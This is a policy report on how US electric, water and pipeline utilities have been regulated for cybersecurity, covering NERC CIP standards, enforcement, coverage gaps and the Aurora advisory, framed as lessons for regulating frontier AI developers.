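# Mandatory and voluntary security rules for utilities, and what their record predicts for frontier AI

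## The sectors compared and the ways to measure success

Thousands of companies and local governments run the networks that carry electricity, water and fuel across the United States. The federal government counts all three as critical infrastructure but has treated their computer security very differently. Companies that run the high-voltage grid have had to follow cybersecurity standards since 2008, with audits and fines. Pipeline operators had only voluntary guidance until 2021, when a cyberattack on Colonial Pipeline led to the first binding orders. The federal government still does not require most water utilities to adopt any particular security measure. Governments now face a similar choice between mandatory and voluntary rules for developers of the most capable AI models (frontier AI), whose safety duties began as public promises. The older sectors have a long record of both approaches.

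### Who runs the grid, the water systems and the pipelines

Almost 3,000 utilities delivered electricity to American customers in 2017, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Investor-owned utilities served 72% of U.S. electricity customers in 2017* (2019). Shareholders owned just 168 of them, but these averaged 654,600 customers each. Cities, states and other public bodies ran 1,958 utilities, which averaged 12,100 customers. The other 812 were cooperatives, which belong to their members, and averaged 24,500.

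The binding security rules apply mainly to the Bulk Electric System, the large generators, high-voltage lines and control centers that move power between regions. In general it includes equipment at 100 kilovolts or higher and leaves out local distribution. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the agency in charge, approves standards that an industry-funded body, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), writes and enforces. Texas RE (2026), the regional body that monitors compliance in Texas, cites the federal rule that every user, owner and operator of the bulk system outside Alaska and Hawaii must register. In June 2025 the register held 1,492 US companies, according to FERC (Federal Register, 2026). These "registered entities" overlap only partly with the 3,000 utilities, since a company that owns one large power plant may have to register even if it serves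 no households. FERC estimates that only about 400 registered entities have to meet most of the security standards.

The water sector is far more fragmented. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) counts nearly 49,500 community water systems, which serve the same homes all year. Of these, 81% serve 3,300 people or fewer and together reach only 7% of customers. Fewer than a tenth serve 10,000 people or more, but they supply 84% of customers. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman, 2026), testimony from a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress), gives over 153,000 drinking water systems and 16,500 wastewater systems. The larger drinking water total includes places like schools and campgrounds that have their own wells.

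The Congressional Research Service's *Paying for Drinking Water* (2024) reports that local governments own about half of community water systems and private entities own almost all the rest, but more than 95% of the private systems are small. As a result, 84% of Americans get their water from a local government utility. Teodoro (2020), a researcher on water policy, describes this proportion as the reverse of the energy sector's. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is responsible for the water sector's security.

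The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) oversees the physical security and cybersecurity of more than 2.7 million miles of pipeline, according to a 2018 GAO review. More than 3,000 companies, most of them private, operate these lines, according to E&E News' *TSA’s oversight isn’t ensuring pipeline security, GAO reports*. TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity under OMB Review* (2026) estimates 100 respondents a year for its voluntary cybersecurity reviews and binding cybersecurity directive combined, about 3% of the operators.

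These differences in size complicate any comparison of results. A utility with 650,000 customers can pay for a security team by adding a tiny amount to each bill. Over half of community water systems serve fewer than 500 people, and one specialist's salary would be a heavy expense for them. Hinchman adds that water systems have to pay for clean-water compliance and cybersecurity with the same money. Part of any security gap between the grid and the water sector could therefore exist even under identical rules.

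### Operational technology and exposed controllers

All three sectors depend on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. Programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers wired to sensors and machinery, do much of the direct control. In a water system, a PLC might read the level in a storage tank, start a pump when the level drops below a set point and stop it when the tank is full. An operator watches the readings on a screen and changes the set points when necessary.

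Utilities once protected such equipment with an air gap, a physical separation from other networks. *Securing U.S. Critical Infrastructure against Evolving Cyber Threats*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, describes how these gaps shrank as operators adopted internet connections for efficiency and remote management. With remote management, a utility whose pumping stations are miles apart can adjust them all from one desk.

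The same connection can let in an intruder. If a controller is reachable at a public internet address, anyone who scans for such devices can find it and try to log in. Regional staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that helps infrastructure operators with computer security, have observed that many water systems have not taken even basic steps such as changing default passwords, according to Hinchman. An intruder in a utility's billing system can steal data or stop invoices, while one who reaches a controller can stop a pump, change a chemical dose or falsify the reading on the operator's screen. In November 2023 an Iran-affiliated group hacked a Pennsylvania water system, and workers had to halt pumping at one station and run the system by hand.

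Ordinary office security does not always suit control systems. *Beyond the IT Checklist* (Jablonski, Wells and colleagues, 2026) describes how a lockout after three failed passwords, which stops attackers from guessing their way into an office network, has shut operators out of a building's control system during an emergency. Automatic software updates have also forced unplanned downtime in industrial control software. Security rules for utilities have to allow for such problems, which is one reason they often let operators choose their own methods.

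### Four parts of a security regime

A fully mandatory regime has security duties set by law or by rules made under it, checks by someone outside the company, and penalties for violations. In a voluntary regime, a company can disregard the guidance without legal penalty. Most real arrangements fall between the two, so it helps to look separately at coverage, the content of the rules, outside checking, and the consequences of violations.

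**Coverage** means which companies, and which of their machines, a rule applies to. Federal water law requires a risk assessment only from community systems serving more than 3,300 people. That exempts four in five systems but only 7% of customers, so whether the threshold looks very lax or quite sensible depends on which of the two is counted. On the grid, coverage also varies within each company. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards rate systems as high, medium or low impact, according to the harm their loss could do to the Bulk Electric System, and most requirements apply only to high and medium systems. The standards don't cover the neighborhood lines that bring power to houses, and CSIS considers this a flaw.

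The rules' requirements range from a specific technical measure to a document. The CIP standards set results and let each company decide how to reach them. TSA requires critical pipeline operators to write their own cybersecurity plans and, once it approves them, to carry out every measure. The water law requires an assessment and an emergency response plan but sets no security standard for utilities to meet.

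Rules of this last kind are common. Jablonski and colleagues coded 292 federal policy documents and sorted 218 of the requirements by purpose. They classified 139 as meant to anticipate attacks, mostly administrative and planning duties, and found few demands for engineering evidence that a control would keep equipment safe. Their sample leans heavily toward defense documents, and they measured what policies require, so the finding is limited evidence of what utilities do.

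**Checking** shows whether a company has done what a rule requires. Under self-certification, a company tells its regulator that it has done a task, and nobody has to inspect the work. Large water systems certify their risk assessments to EPA this way every five years without submitting the assessments themselves. Companies' claims can differ widely from inspection results. Jablonski and colleagues cite a 2025 industry survey in which 69% of defense contractors claimed to comply with a federal security standard, but only 30% passed verified assessments.

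**The cost of breaking a rule** depends on the penalty and the chance of getting caught. If a regulator can fine a company $1 million but has a 1% chance of finding the violation in a given year, the expected cost is $10,000 a year, far less than a competent engineer's salary. A $100,000 fine with a 50% chance of discovery costs five times as much. Bad publicity and corrective orders add to the cost, but only if somebody notices the violation. Federal agencies also have binding security duties, but auditors criticize an agency that misses one, whereas a company might face a fine. *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026) reports that government auditors say agencies have not met security requirements for operational technology.

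| | Electric grid | Water | Pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Registered entities; local distribution mostly outside | Community systems serving more than 3,300 people | Operators that TSA designates as critical |
| Content | CIP standards, stricter for higher impact ratings | Risk assessment and emergency plan, with a review every five years | Security plan that TSA must approve; incident response plan with a yearly test |
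| Outside checking | Audits by NERC and its regional bodies | Self-certification, with some EPA inspections | TSA reviews plans and can inspect records |
| Cost of a breach | Fines and corrective orders | EPA enforcement action | TSA enforcement action, including fines |

The arrangements in the three sectors range from voluntary to mandatory. A water system for 400 people is at the voluntary end and does not have to make an assessment or report to anyone. Pipeline operators before 2021 were a little closer to the mandatory end. TSA staff visited company headquarters to discuss security, but a company could decline. Large water systems have a legal duty, but the regulator mostly takes their word that they have met it. Critical pipeline operators now need approval in advance, and the biggest grid control centers, which have detailed standards and regular audits, are closest to the mandatory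 end.

Rules also differ in how long they last. TSA has imposed its pipeline requirements through annual security directives, and in November 2024 it proposed a lasting regulation to build on them (TSA, 2024). A company deciding whether to rebuild its network has reason to care whether the requirements will continue after the directive expires.

### Three kinds of evidence

Enforcement records measure compliance. NERC logs every failure to meet one of its requirements as a noncompliance, whether a company reviewed one software patch late or had no security program at all, so a raw total mixes minor lapses with serious ones. The total also rises when inspectors work harder. A sector without rules has no violations to record, just as a small water system cannot violate a law that exempts it.

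Audits and scans come closer to measuring actual security, since they test which controls are in place. In 2024 EPA's inspector general scanned 1,062 water systems serving at least 50,000 people each and found critical or high-risk weaknesses in 97 of them, about 9%. The same year, EPA reported that more than 70% of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of the assessment law. The figures differ partly because a utility can have a deficient emergency plan but no serious weakness exposed to the internet, or the reverse. The two groups of utilities also differed, and inspectors may choose utilities they already suspect. An outside scan can't detect weaknesses behind the public-facing network, such as a password that every employee shares, and an audit describes one moment, often one the company had time to prepare for.

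Incident counts are the closest measure of the harm the rules exist to prevent, but they are poor. Hinchman says that national reporting requirements are still under development and that the full scope of water incidents is unknown. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require infrastructure operators to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) noted in July that the implementing rule had missed its statutory deadline. The rule was still awaiting White House review in November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

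Incident counts also depend on attackers' intentions. A poorly defended utility may go years without harm because nobody has attacked it or because an intruder is waiting. CSIS reports that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group with links to China, kept access to the operational network of a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, for nearly a year. The group sought operating procedures and the layout of the grid, which would be useful in a later attack, but a count of blackouts would have missed the intrusion.

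### Detection bias

The most serious problem with incident counts is that a company can report only what it finds. Suppose sector A suffers 10 intrusions in a year and finds 8, while sector B suffers 60 and finds 6. The published figures are 8 for A and 6 for B, so A appears to be the weaker sector. In fact B suffered six times as many intrusions and missed 54 of them, while A missed 2.

The arithmetic is simple:

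reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected

A detects 10 × 0.8 = 8 intrusions, and B detects 60 × 0.1 = 6. A has the higher count, although B had six times as many actual intrusions, because A's detection rate is eight times B's. When detection rates differ by a larger factor than actual intrusions do, as they do here, the published ranking is reversed.

According to GAO, the energy sector accounted for 35% of the 796 infrastructure incidents reported to the Department of Homeland Security from 2013 to 2015. We can't tell from this count whether attackers favored energy companies or whether those companies were better at noticing attacks and readier to report them.

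Detection bias also distorts comparisons over time. If sector B came under a new rule that halved its intrusions to 30 and raised its detection rate to 80%, reported incidents would rise from 6 to 24. Critics could cite that increase as proof that regulation had failed, even though actual intrusions had fallen by half. Reported incidents would also rise under a rule that required reporting without improving defenses.

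The example treats A and B as sectors of similar size, but the number of operators matters too. If A had 1,500 operators, roughly the number on NERC's register, its 10 intrusions would be one for every 150 operators. If B had 50,000, roughly the number of community water systems, its 60 intrusions would be one for every 830 or so. A typical operator in B would then be less likely to suffer an intrusion, even though B's total was higher. The choice between the rate per operator and the total depends on the question, and for public harm the number of people each operator serves may matter more than either.

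Nobody can observe the detection rate directly, but when intruders stay in a network for a long time, as in Littleton, it suggests that the company's monitoring is weak. So does a pattern in which outsiders, such as the police or a security firm, discover most of the break-ins. Counts of physical disruptions are less biased by weak monitoring, because people notice a dry tap or an overflowing tank whether or not the utility watches its network. Such disruptions are rare, though, so a single bad month like July 2026, when attacks on water systems were reported in at least seven states, can outweigh several quiet years.

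## How the grid security rules are written and enforced

Electric utilities worked under voluntary reliability rules for almost forty years before Congress made such rules binding. In November 1965 a blackout cut power to about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. Utilities responded in 1968 by founding the council that became NERC, which published operating rules and relied on its members to follow them. Compliance was still voluntary in April 2005, when NERC issued a new set of measurable standards. According to FERC, nobody could fine a utility for ignoring them. NERC itself supported a binding law.

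### From the 2003 blackout to Order 706

The blackout of August 2003 persuaded Congress to legislate. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Protecting the Electric Grid from Cybersecurity Threats* (2008), the transcript of a hearing, includes an estimate that 50 million people lost power, eight people died, and the blackout cost up to $10 billion. Fred Upton, a Michigan congressman who helped negotiate the resulting law, called the blackout "the engine that drove the train."

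That law, the Energy Policy Act of 2005, added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. Under section 215, FERC certifies one organization to write and enforce reliability standards, and it chose NERC in 2006. The section's definition of reliability explicitly includes protection against cyberattacks. *Protecting the Electric Grid from Cyber Security Threats* (Kelliher, 2008), testimony by FERC's chairman, describes an unusual division of power in which FERC can approve a proposed standard, send it back (a "remand"), or order NERC to write one on a given subject, but can't write or edit a standard itself.

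The industry had two main arguments for continuing to write the standards itself. Susan Kelly, who represented city-owned utilities at the 2008 hearing, said that utilities knew the cheapest ways to make a standard work. She also said that Canadian utilities follow NERC's standards and would object to rules from a US agency. Lawmakers have since proposed a similar arrangement for water utilities.

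NERC sent FERC eight CIP standards in August 2006. FERC approved them on January 18, 2008, in Order 706, *Mandatory Reliability Standards for Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2008), but thought they gave companies too much discretion. A utility could apply the standards using "reasonable business judgment." Some measures applied only "where technically feasible," and the standards never counted replacing equipment as feasible. A utility could also skip certain steps if it documented its "acceptance of risk." Each utility drew up its own list of the facilities the rules covered.

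Since FERC couldn't strike these clauses, it approved the standards and ordered NERC to remove or tighten the loopholes, which stayed in force while NERC worked on replacements. In 2012 FERC gave NERC until March 31, 2013, more than five years after Order 706, to file standards that fully complied with it.

### The Aurora advisory

Before the CIP standards took hold, FERC was able to see how utilities responded to a newly discovered weakness when compliance was optional. In a 2007 test code-named Aurora, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory showed that a hacker could wreck a generator remotely. The attacker opens the circuit breaker that connects the generator to the grid, lets the generator fall slightly out of sync, and closes the breaker again. The grid then forces the generator back into sync, and a few repetitions can destroy it.

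On June 21, 2007, NERC sent utilities an advisory with protective measures, some to finish within 60 days and the rest within 180. In October it told Congress that utilities covering about 75% of the transmission grid had carried out the measures or started on them. Langevin (2008), the congressman who led the inquiry, testified in *Statement of James R. Langevin* that his committee later learned NERC had sent its survey two days after giving that figure. Kelliher (2008) reports in *Implications of Cyber Vulnerabilities* that a utility could answer the survey only with "complete," "in progress" or "not performing," without naming the equipment involved.

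FERC first planned to compel detailed answers. Trade associations worried that sensitive information would leak, so its staff asked for volunteers instead and interviewed 30 utilities for six to eight hours each. Kelliher gave the House committee the results in September 2008, about 15 months after the advisory:

| Finding | Utilities (of 30) |
|---|---|
| Had followed the advisory in full | 7 |
| Had taken some of the steps | 23 |
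| Had actually fixed the Aurora weakness | 2 |
| Were still vulnerable, in FERC's view | 28 |

One utility had reportedly given itself ten years to comply. Another had never changed the factory-installed user names and passwords on its control computers.

These numbers are often taken as evidence that voluntary rules don't work, and Joseph McClelland, FERC's reliability director, read them that way. According to the trade newspaper Defense Daily, he told a later House hearing that only compulsion could assure compliance. A utility executive at the same hearing objected to his account of how the industry had responded. The sample was small, and because the utilities were volunteers, the industry as a whole may have done worse. NERC, which had not seen the detailed results, said it had no reason to think them unrepresentative.

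The reasons so few utilities complied are less clear. All 30 asked FERC for more technical information. Some confused the advisory's deadlines with the longer ones in the new CIP standards, and others wrongly assumed that their equipment wasn't exposed. NERC argued that utilities needed more engineering detail than the advisory could give without helping attackers. An official at NRECA, the association of electric cooperatives, had heard about the weakness in March 2007, but the Department of Homeland Security had barred him from telling even key colleagues. At least five of the seven utilities that followed the advisory in full remained vulnerable, so making the same text mandatory would not have protected them.

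The nuclear industry had the same warning and issued a requirement to its members on June 20, one day before NERC's advisory. Langevin said the industry was well on its way to carrying out the measures by October, and he credited the difference to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to issue binding requirements. This is some evidence for his explanation, but nuclear operators were already used to a much stricter regulator, and FERC did not put them through the same interviews. Langevin also noted that some equipment vulnerable to an Aurora attack fell outside the new CIP standards, so NERC couldn't have ordered a fix even after the standards took effect.

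Kelliher used the findings to ask for emergency powers because writing a standard took years. In 2015, Congress gave such powers to the Secretary of Energy instead, allowing the Secretary to order utilities to act once the president declares a grid security emergency.

### How a standard gets written

Standards for less urgent problems go through NERC's ordinary process. It starts with a formal request, which may come from the industry or follow an order from FERC. NERC posts the request for comment, and a team of industry volunteers drafts the standard, posts it, and revises it. Some drafts also go through field tests.

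The draft then goes to a ballot. To pass, at least 75% of the people who signed up to vote must take part, and two-thirds of the vote, weighted by industry sector, must be in favor. The weighting stops the largest sector from deciding the result alone. For example, if 100 transmission owners vote 90 to 10 against a draft while 20 large customers and 20 state regulators all support it, only 50 of the 140 ballots (36%) are in favor. But the yes shares in the three sectors are 10%, 100% and 100%, which average 70%, so the draft passes. NERC's real ballots have more sectors and give less weight to those with very few voters.

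If the ballot succeeds and NERC's board adopts the standard, NERC sends it to FERC. FERC may approve a standard that it finds "just, reasonable, not unduly discriminatory or preferential, and in the public interest." When FERC finds a standard useful but too weak, it usually approves it and orders improvements, as it did in Order 706. A remand would leave the grid with no new protection while the volunteers started again.

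NERC has a faster procedure that can produce a standard in 60 days, though Kelliher doubted in 2008 that NERC could meet that schedule. He also warned that public drafting could reveal a weakness before anyone had fixed it. NERC has been trying to modernize the process. It scheduled a vote on changes for October 2026, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards.

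### What the CIP standards require

The original eight standards contained more than 160 requirements and sub-requirements. A utility had to identify the computers that mattered to the grid, put someone in charge of their security, and run background checks and training for anyone with access to them. It had to draw an electronic boundary around these systems, control every connection that crossed it, and keep the machines behind a physical barrier. Other requirements covered routine upkeep, such as managing software patches and accounts, and plans for reporting attacks and recovering from them. Later standards added duties concerning equipment suppliers, changes to system settings, and the protection of sensitive documents. Low-impact sites have far fewer duties, which has caused long disputes. In March, FERC (2026) approved stronger protections for these sites, including checks on the identity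 of remote users.

### One substation from registration to penalty

In a hypothetical substation, three 345-kilovolt lines meet, each running to a different substation. The owner has to register with NERC as a transmission owner, because the lines are well above the 100-kilovolt threshold. NERC registers companies by function, so a business that fits no category has no duties under the standards. When FERC ordered NERC in July 2026 to write standards for large computing loads, such as data centers, it also ordered changes to NERC's rules that would let NERC register the companies behind them, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Regulatory Affairs news highlights* (2026).

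Next the owner works out the impact rating of the substation's computer systems. Systems that run equipment at 500 kilovolts or more are at least medium impact. Systems that run equipment at 200 to 499 kilovolts are medium impact if the substation connects to at least three others and its lines total more than 3,000 points. Each line of 200 to 299 kilovolts counts for 700 points and each line of 300 to 499 kilovolts for 1,300.

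3 lines × 1,300 points = 3,900, so the rating is medium.

A substation with four 230-kilovolt lines would score 2,800 points and stay at low impact, while a fifth line would bring it to 3,500 and make it medium. Only large control centers are rated high. FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard CIP-002-8* (2026) approved a newer version of the rating standard in March, which also sets a 6,000-point threshold for some smaller control centers.

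The owner of a system with a medium rating must check for new security patches at least every 35 days. If an engineer goes on leave and the check happens after 44 days, the owner is expected to notice the lapse and report it to its regional body, one of six that monitor compliance on NERC's behalf. If the owner doesn't report it, an auditor may find the gap later by comparing the dates in the company's records. At least every three years, the regional bodies audit the companies that operate the transmission system in real time. They audit other companies on a schedule that depends on each company's risk. Between audits, they use self-certifications, spot checks and investigations.

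The regional body then scores the violation in two ways. Each requirement has a fixed risk factor (lower, medium or high), which reflects how much harm violating it could do to the grid. The severity level (lower, moderate, high or severe) measures how far the company fell short. The patch rule has a medium risk factor, and a nine-day delay falls in the lowest severity level. Reviewers also consider how dangerous the actual violation was, including whether any of the missed patches fixed a serious flaw and whether other defenses would have stopped an attacker.

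Whatever the score, the company must correct the problem and take steps to keep it from happening again. Here it might finish the overdue review and train a second engineer to do the job. The case can then end in one of four ways:

| Outcome | Typical use | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance exception | Minimal risk | None |
| Find, Fix, Track and Report | Minimal or moderate risk | None |
| Spreadsheet notice of penalty | More serious than the above, but still fairly routine | Small or none |
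| Full notice of penalty | Serious risk, or a long or repeated failure | Usually |

The late patch review in our example would almost certainly end as a compliance exception. If the company had gone years without any patch program, it would more likely negotiate a settlement, and NERC would file a notice of penalty with FERC. The penalty takes effect after 30 days unless FERC decides to review it or the company appeals.

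After FERC adjusted it for inflation in January 2025, the maximum fine was $1,584,648 per violation per day. At that rate, the nine-day delay could in theory lead to a fine of more than $14 million, but Section 215 prevents this by requiring penalties to bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and to take account of the company's efforts to fix it. The maximum matters mainly for long-running failures, and the fines NERC imposes are far smaller.

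This system took time to build. When enforcement began, only one of the eight regional bodies of the time had any experience enforcing reliability standards, according to the *Statement of Chairman Joseph T. Kelliher on Audit Guidance* (2009).

### CIP-015 and the speed of rule-making

Older CIP standards concentrate on keeping intruders outside a utility's electronic boundary. An intruder who gets past it, perhaps with a supplier's stolen login, can move from machine to machine with little chance of detection. The newest standard, CIP-015, requires utilities to monitor traffic inside the boundary, investigate anything abnormal, and protect the monitoring records so that an attacker can't erase them.

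| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | FERC proposes a requirement for internal monitoring |
| January 19, 2023 | Order 887 directs NERC to write a standard |
| June 24, 2024 | NERC files CIP-015-1 |
| June 26, 2025 | Order 907 approves it and directs NERC to widen it |
| July 1, 2026 | NERC files CIP-015-2 |
| August 10, 2026 | FERC approves CIP-015-2 |
| October 1, 2028 | Monitoring begins for high-impact systems and for medium-impact control centers with outside connections |
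| October 1, 2029 | CIP-015-2 takes over and adds the systems that control access to those sites |
| October 1, 2030 | Monitoring begins at other medium-impact sites with outside connections |
| October 1, 2031 | Access-control systems for those other sites are added |

The first companies will therefore have to comply five years and eight months after FERC's directive. Our substation, if it has an outside connection, would have until October 2030.

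Drafting and the industry ballot took up only part of this time. FERC's *Internal Network Security Monitoring* (2023), the text of Order 887, gave NERC 15 months from the order's effective date to file a standard, and NERC met the deadline. It filed about 17 months after the directive, and FERC took another 12 months to approve the standard. The remaining 39 months, more than half of the total, are for utilities to buy and install equipment, on a schedule that FERC also approved.

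The second version exists because FERC and NERC read the directive differently. In Order 887, FERC asked for monitoring across the "CIP-networked environment" without defining the term, and NERC took it to mean networks inside the electronic boundary. FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), the text of Order 907, called that too narrow. The systems that check logins and badges often sit outside the boundary, and an attacker who takes one over can enter as a trusted user.

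NERC accepted the extension, but five trade associations opposed it. They cited tight budgets and staff shortages, and warned that extra monitoring would overwhelm analysts with false alarms. They wanted FERC to wait for a feasibility study after the first version took effect. FERC declined and gave NERC 12 months to write the changes. The disagreement probably delayed the wider protection by about a year, since the access systems are scheduled one year after the sites they protect.

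Other revisions have taken much longer. NERC opened a project in 2016 to adapt the CIP standards to virtualization, in which one physical computer does the work of several. FERC approved the results in March 2026. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) says that the 11 revised standards take effect on July 1, 2028, though utilities may adopt them early.

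## Which equipment the grid rules cover and how utilities have responded

The first versions of the CIP standards let each utility decide which of its computers they covered. The utility had to use a risk assessment to name its "critical assets", meaning the plants, substations and control centers whose loss would affect the reliability of the bulk grid. It then named its "critical cyber assets", the computers that those sites needed to run. A utility that named no critical cyber assets could ignore nearly all the other requirements.

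### The 2009 survey of critical assets

NERC asked its registered entities to certify which critical assets and critical cyber assets they had named by the end of 2008. Its chief security officer, Michael Assante, reported the results to the industry on April 7, 2009, in *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*. Only 31% of the companies that answered had named at least one critical asset, and 23% had named at least one critical cyber asset.

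Assante had partly expected these totals, since most of the small companies on NERC's register own nothing that deserves the highest priority. He was more worried that only 29% of the companies that owned or ran power plants, and fewer than 63% of transmission owners, had named a critical asset. In two of the groups on NERC's rollout schedule, 73% of companies appeared to own nothing whose loss would affect the grid, and he promised to find out whether that was accurate.

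Assante thought utilities were planning for attacks the way they plan for random breakdowns. Engineers design the grid to survive the loss of its most important single element, so almost any one plant or substation looks dispensable. That works well for breakdowns, but an attacker can strike several sites at once, or make equipment misbehave instead of shutting it down. If a company owns six substations and the grid could survive losing any one of them, the company could reasonably list none as critical. But if all six share a remote-access system, one stolen password puts all of them at risk. He suggested that utilities assume every asset is critical and then rule out the ones they can show are not.

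The survey is weaker evidence of neglect than it looks because it gave small companies the same weight as companies with many more generators, as FERC's chairman, Wellinghoff (2009), told Congress in the *2009 FERC Cybersecurity Letter*. If the 29% of generation companies that named an asset owned 80% of the country's capacity, the result would be reassuring, but if they owned 20%, most of the fleet would be unprotected. FERC did not know which was closer to the truth, but Wellinghoff still called the issue serious.

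Utilities also had a financial reason to keep their lists short, because every asset they named brought new duties and possible fines, while customers bear most of the cost of a blackout. That December, NERC (2009) told utilities to review their lists again without waiting for the next version of the standards. Compliance deadlines for any asset named before April 1, 2010 would run from that date, so a utility gained no extra time by waiting until then to name it.

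### Fixed criteria

In Order 706, FERC had told NERC to arrange for outside review of the lists. NERC instead wrote fixed criteria for identifying critical assets, which took most of the judgment away from utilities. The criteria were in an attachment to Version 4 of the CIP standards, which NERC submitted to FERC for approval on February 10, 2011, according to FERC's *Proposed Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standards, Version 4* (2011). The ISO/RTO Council (2011), an association of regional grid operators, noted that FERC saw Version 4 as an "interim step" toward what Order 706 required. FERC approved Version 4 in 2012, but Version 4 never took effect because Version 5 replaced it first.

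Version 5 stopped dividing assets into critical and non-critical. Every computer system that matters to the Bulk Electric System now has an impact rating, so a utility can no longer conclude that the rules cover none of its bulk equipment. The ratings took effect in July 2016, more than seven years after Assante's letter.

Utilities still rate their own systems, but an auditor can now check their work against published thresholds. The owner of the substation with three 345-kilovolt lines cannot lower its rating by arguing that neighboring substations would pick up the load. But the thresholds are crude, because one extra line can move a substation from low to medium impact regardless of what it supplies. The criteria also assess most sites one at a time, so they only partly deal with Assante's concern about an attack on many minor sites at once.

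### What the standards leave out

Local distribution is the largest gap in the grid rules' coverage. State and local agencies regulate it, and the H-Diplo essay collection *The Practices and Politics of Cybersecurity Expertise* says these agencies have traditionally focused on prices and reliability for ratepayers, not national security. GAO reported in 2021 that distribution systems were increasingly at risk because utilities were connecting more of their control equipment to other networks. It found that the scale of the damage an attack could cause was not well understood, and that the Department of Energy's plans did not fully address the risk, partly because officials had given priority to the bulk grid. The Littleton utility that Volt Typhoon entered is a local distributor.

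The boundary of the bulk grid has caused disputes. In 2009 Wellinghoff complained that NERC's regional bodies could interpret the 100-kilovolt threshold for themselves, and that the standards did not cover some major facilities serving New York City.

The standards cover low-impact sites but impose few duties on the utilities that run them. The stronger protections that FERC approved in March 2026 apply to low-impact sites with outside network connections. According to the engineering consultancy TRC, utilities will have to check the identity of remote users, protect login details in transit, and detect malicious communications to or between sites. The Trade Associations (2025), a group of utility bodies, told FERC that the changes would reduce the risk of coordinated attacks, which Assante had described 16 years earlier.

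The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest, however, asked NERC to drop the detection requirement, in comments that NERC (2024) published. Bonneville pointed out that medium-impact sites had no similar duty unless they were control centers, so the smaller sites would face the stricter rule. The monitoring that CIP-015 requires will narrow this difference by 2030, but the complaint shows how revising the standards one at a time can make them inconsistent.

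The standards often do not cover small solar, wind and battery plants at all. Under NERC's definition, such a plant is generally part of the Bulk Electric System only if its units total more than 75 megavolt-amperes and connect at 100 kilovolts or more. Thirty plants of 50 megavolt-amperes each would have the combined capacity of a large power station, which could be rated medium impact, but none of them would meet the definition. If one contractor operates all thirty through the same software, an attacker might be able to reach them as easily as a single station.

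### Claims that utilities avoided the rules

Critics have accused some utilities of changing their equipment to escape the standards. In the early versions, a computer generally counted as a critical cyber asset only if it used a "routable" protocol, which can pass messages between networks, or if someone could dial into it. A utility could therefore exempt a substation's computers from the standards by replacing the network link with an older serial line, which joins two devices directly.

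There is little evidence that utilities did this on a large scale. *Economic Impacts of Rules-based versus Risk-based Cybersecurity Regulations in Critical Infrastructure Providers* (Massacci, Ruprai and colleagues) warns that operators may replace regulated equipment with unregulated equipment, but the warning is a reflection from meetings with industry security leaders, and the paper counts no cases. NERC (2023) asked the industry to comment on new definitions covering remote access that starts on a network and continues over a serial line. Its drafters evidently saw a gap there, though companies may have built such links for ordinary engineering reasons. Removing a connection can also help security, because an intruder loses a way in. It does harm when operators can no longer monitor the equipment, or when a converter keeps the equipment reachable from outside while fewer rules apply.

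Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start up, so recovery from a widespread blackout depends on "black start" units, which can start without it. The drafters of Version 5 rated most of these units low impact because they feared that compliance costs would lead owners to withdraw them, according to Dale Peterson's *CIP v3 vs v5 blackstart is low* (2012), a post on an industrial security blog. Peterson objects that the drafters were requiring no technical protection for the machines on which everything else would depend in a blackout. He proposes requiring a network boundary, traffic logs and controls on remote accounts, but not the costliest duties. In 2024 a standards drafter also told Sahin, Sahin and colleagues that the full standards would put small black start plants out of business (*The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*, 2025).

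The fear of withdrawals is well documented and shaped the standard, but the evidence of actual withdrawals is weaker. In a joint study with NERC that began in 2017, FERC staff examined nine utilities, chosen partly because the supply of black start units had changed in their areas. Some had lost units to retirement over the previous decade, but all nine still had enough. Participants mentioned "environmental and other regulations" that took effect around the start of that decade, and the team's summary does not single out the security standards. The study can't show what effect stricter rules would have had, because by then most black start units were already rated low and their owners had little reason to withdraw them.

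The standards may also discourage useful technology. A consultant's post on the industry site Energy Central reports that utilities with high- and medium-impact systems hardly use cloud services to run their control systems, even when they want to. The utilities fear they could not prove compliance, although the standards don't forbid cloud services.

### What practitioners told Sahin and colleagues

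Sahin and colleagues interviewed 22 professionals between May and July 2024, for about an hour each. The interviewees had worked with the standards for 15 years on average. Nineteen had put the standards into practice, eleven had helped draft them and eight had audited them. Many had done more than one of these jobs.

| View | Participants (of 22) |
|---|---|
| The standards provide a useful baseline | 22 |
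| It is unclear which incidents a utility must report | 22 |
| Preparing for an audit takes a great deal of time | 22 |
| Most of the standards are very prescriptive | 19 |
| Fines are essential | 17 |
| Detailed rules go out of date and can weaken security | 16 |
| Some utilities take staff off regular work to prepare for audits | 16 |
| The standards tolerate no deviation | 14 |
| Audit preparation costs more than it adds to security | 10 |

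A prescriptive standard specifies how to do a task. Eight participants thought this necessary, because without exact wording a utility and an auditor can argue endlessly over what counts as compliance. But exact wording goes out of date, as the password rule shows. It requires at least eight characters of at least three types, such as capitals, lowercase letters and numbers. This allows "Summer1!" but not a phrase of five random lowercase words, which would be much harder to guess.

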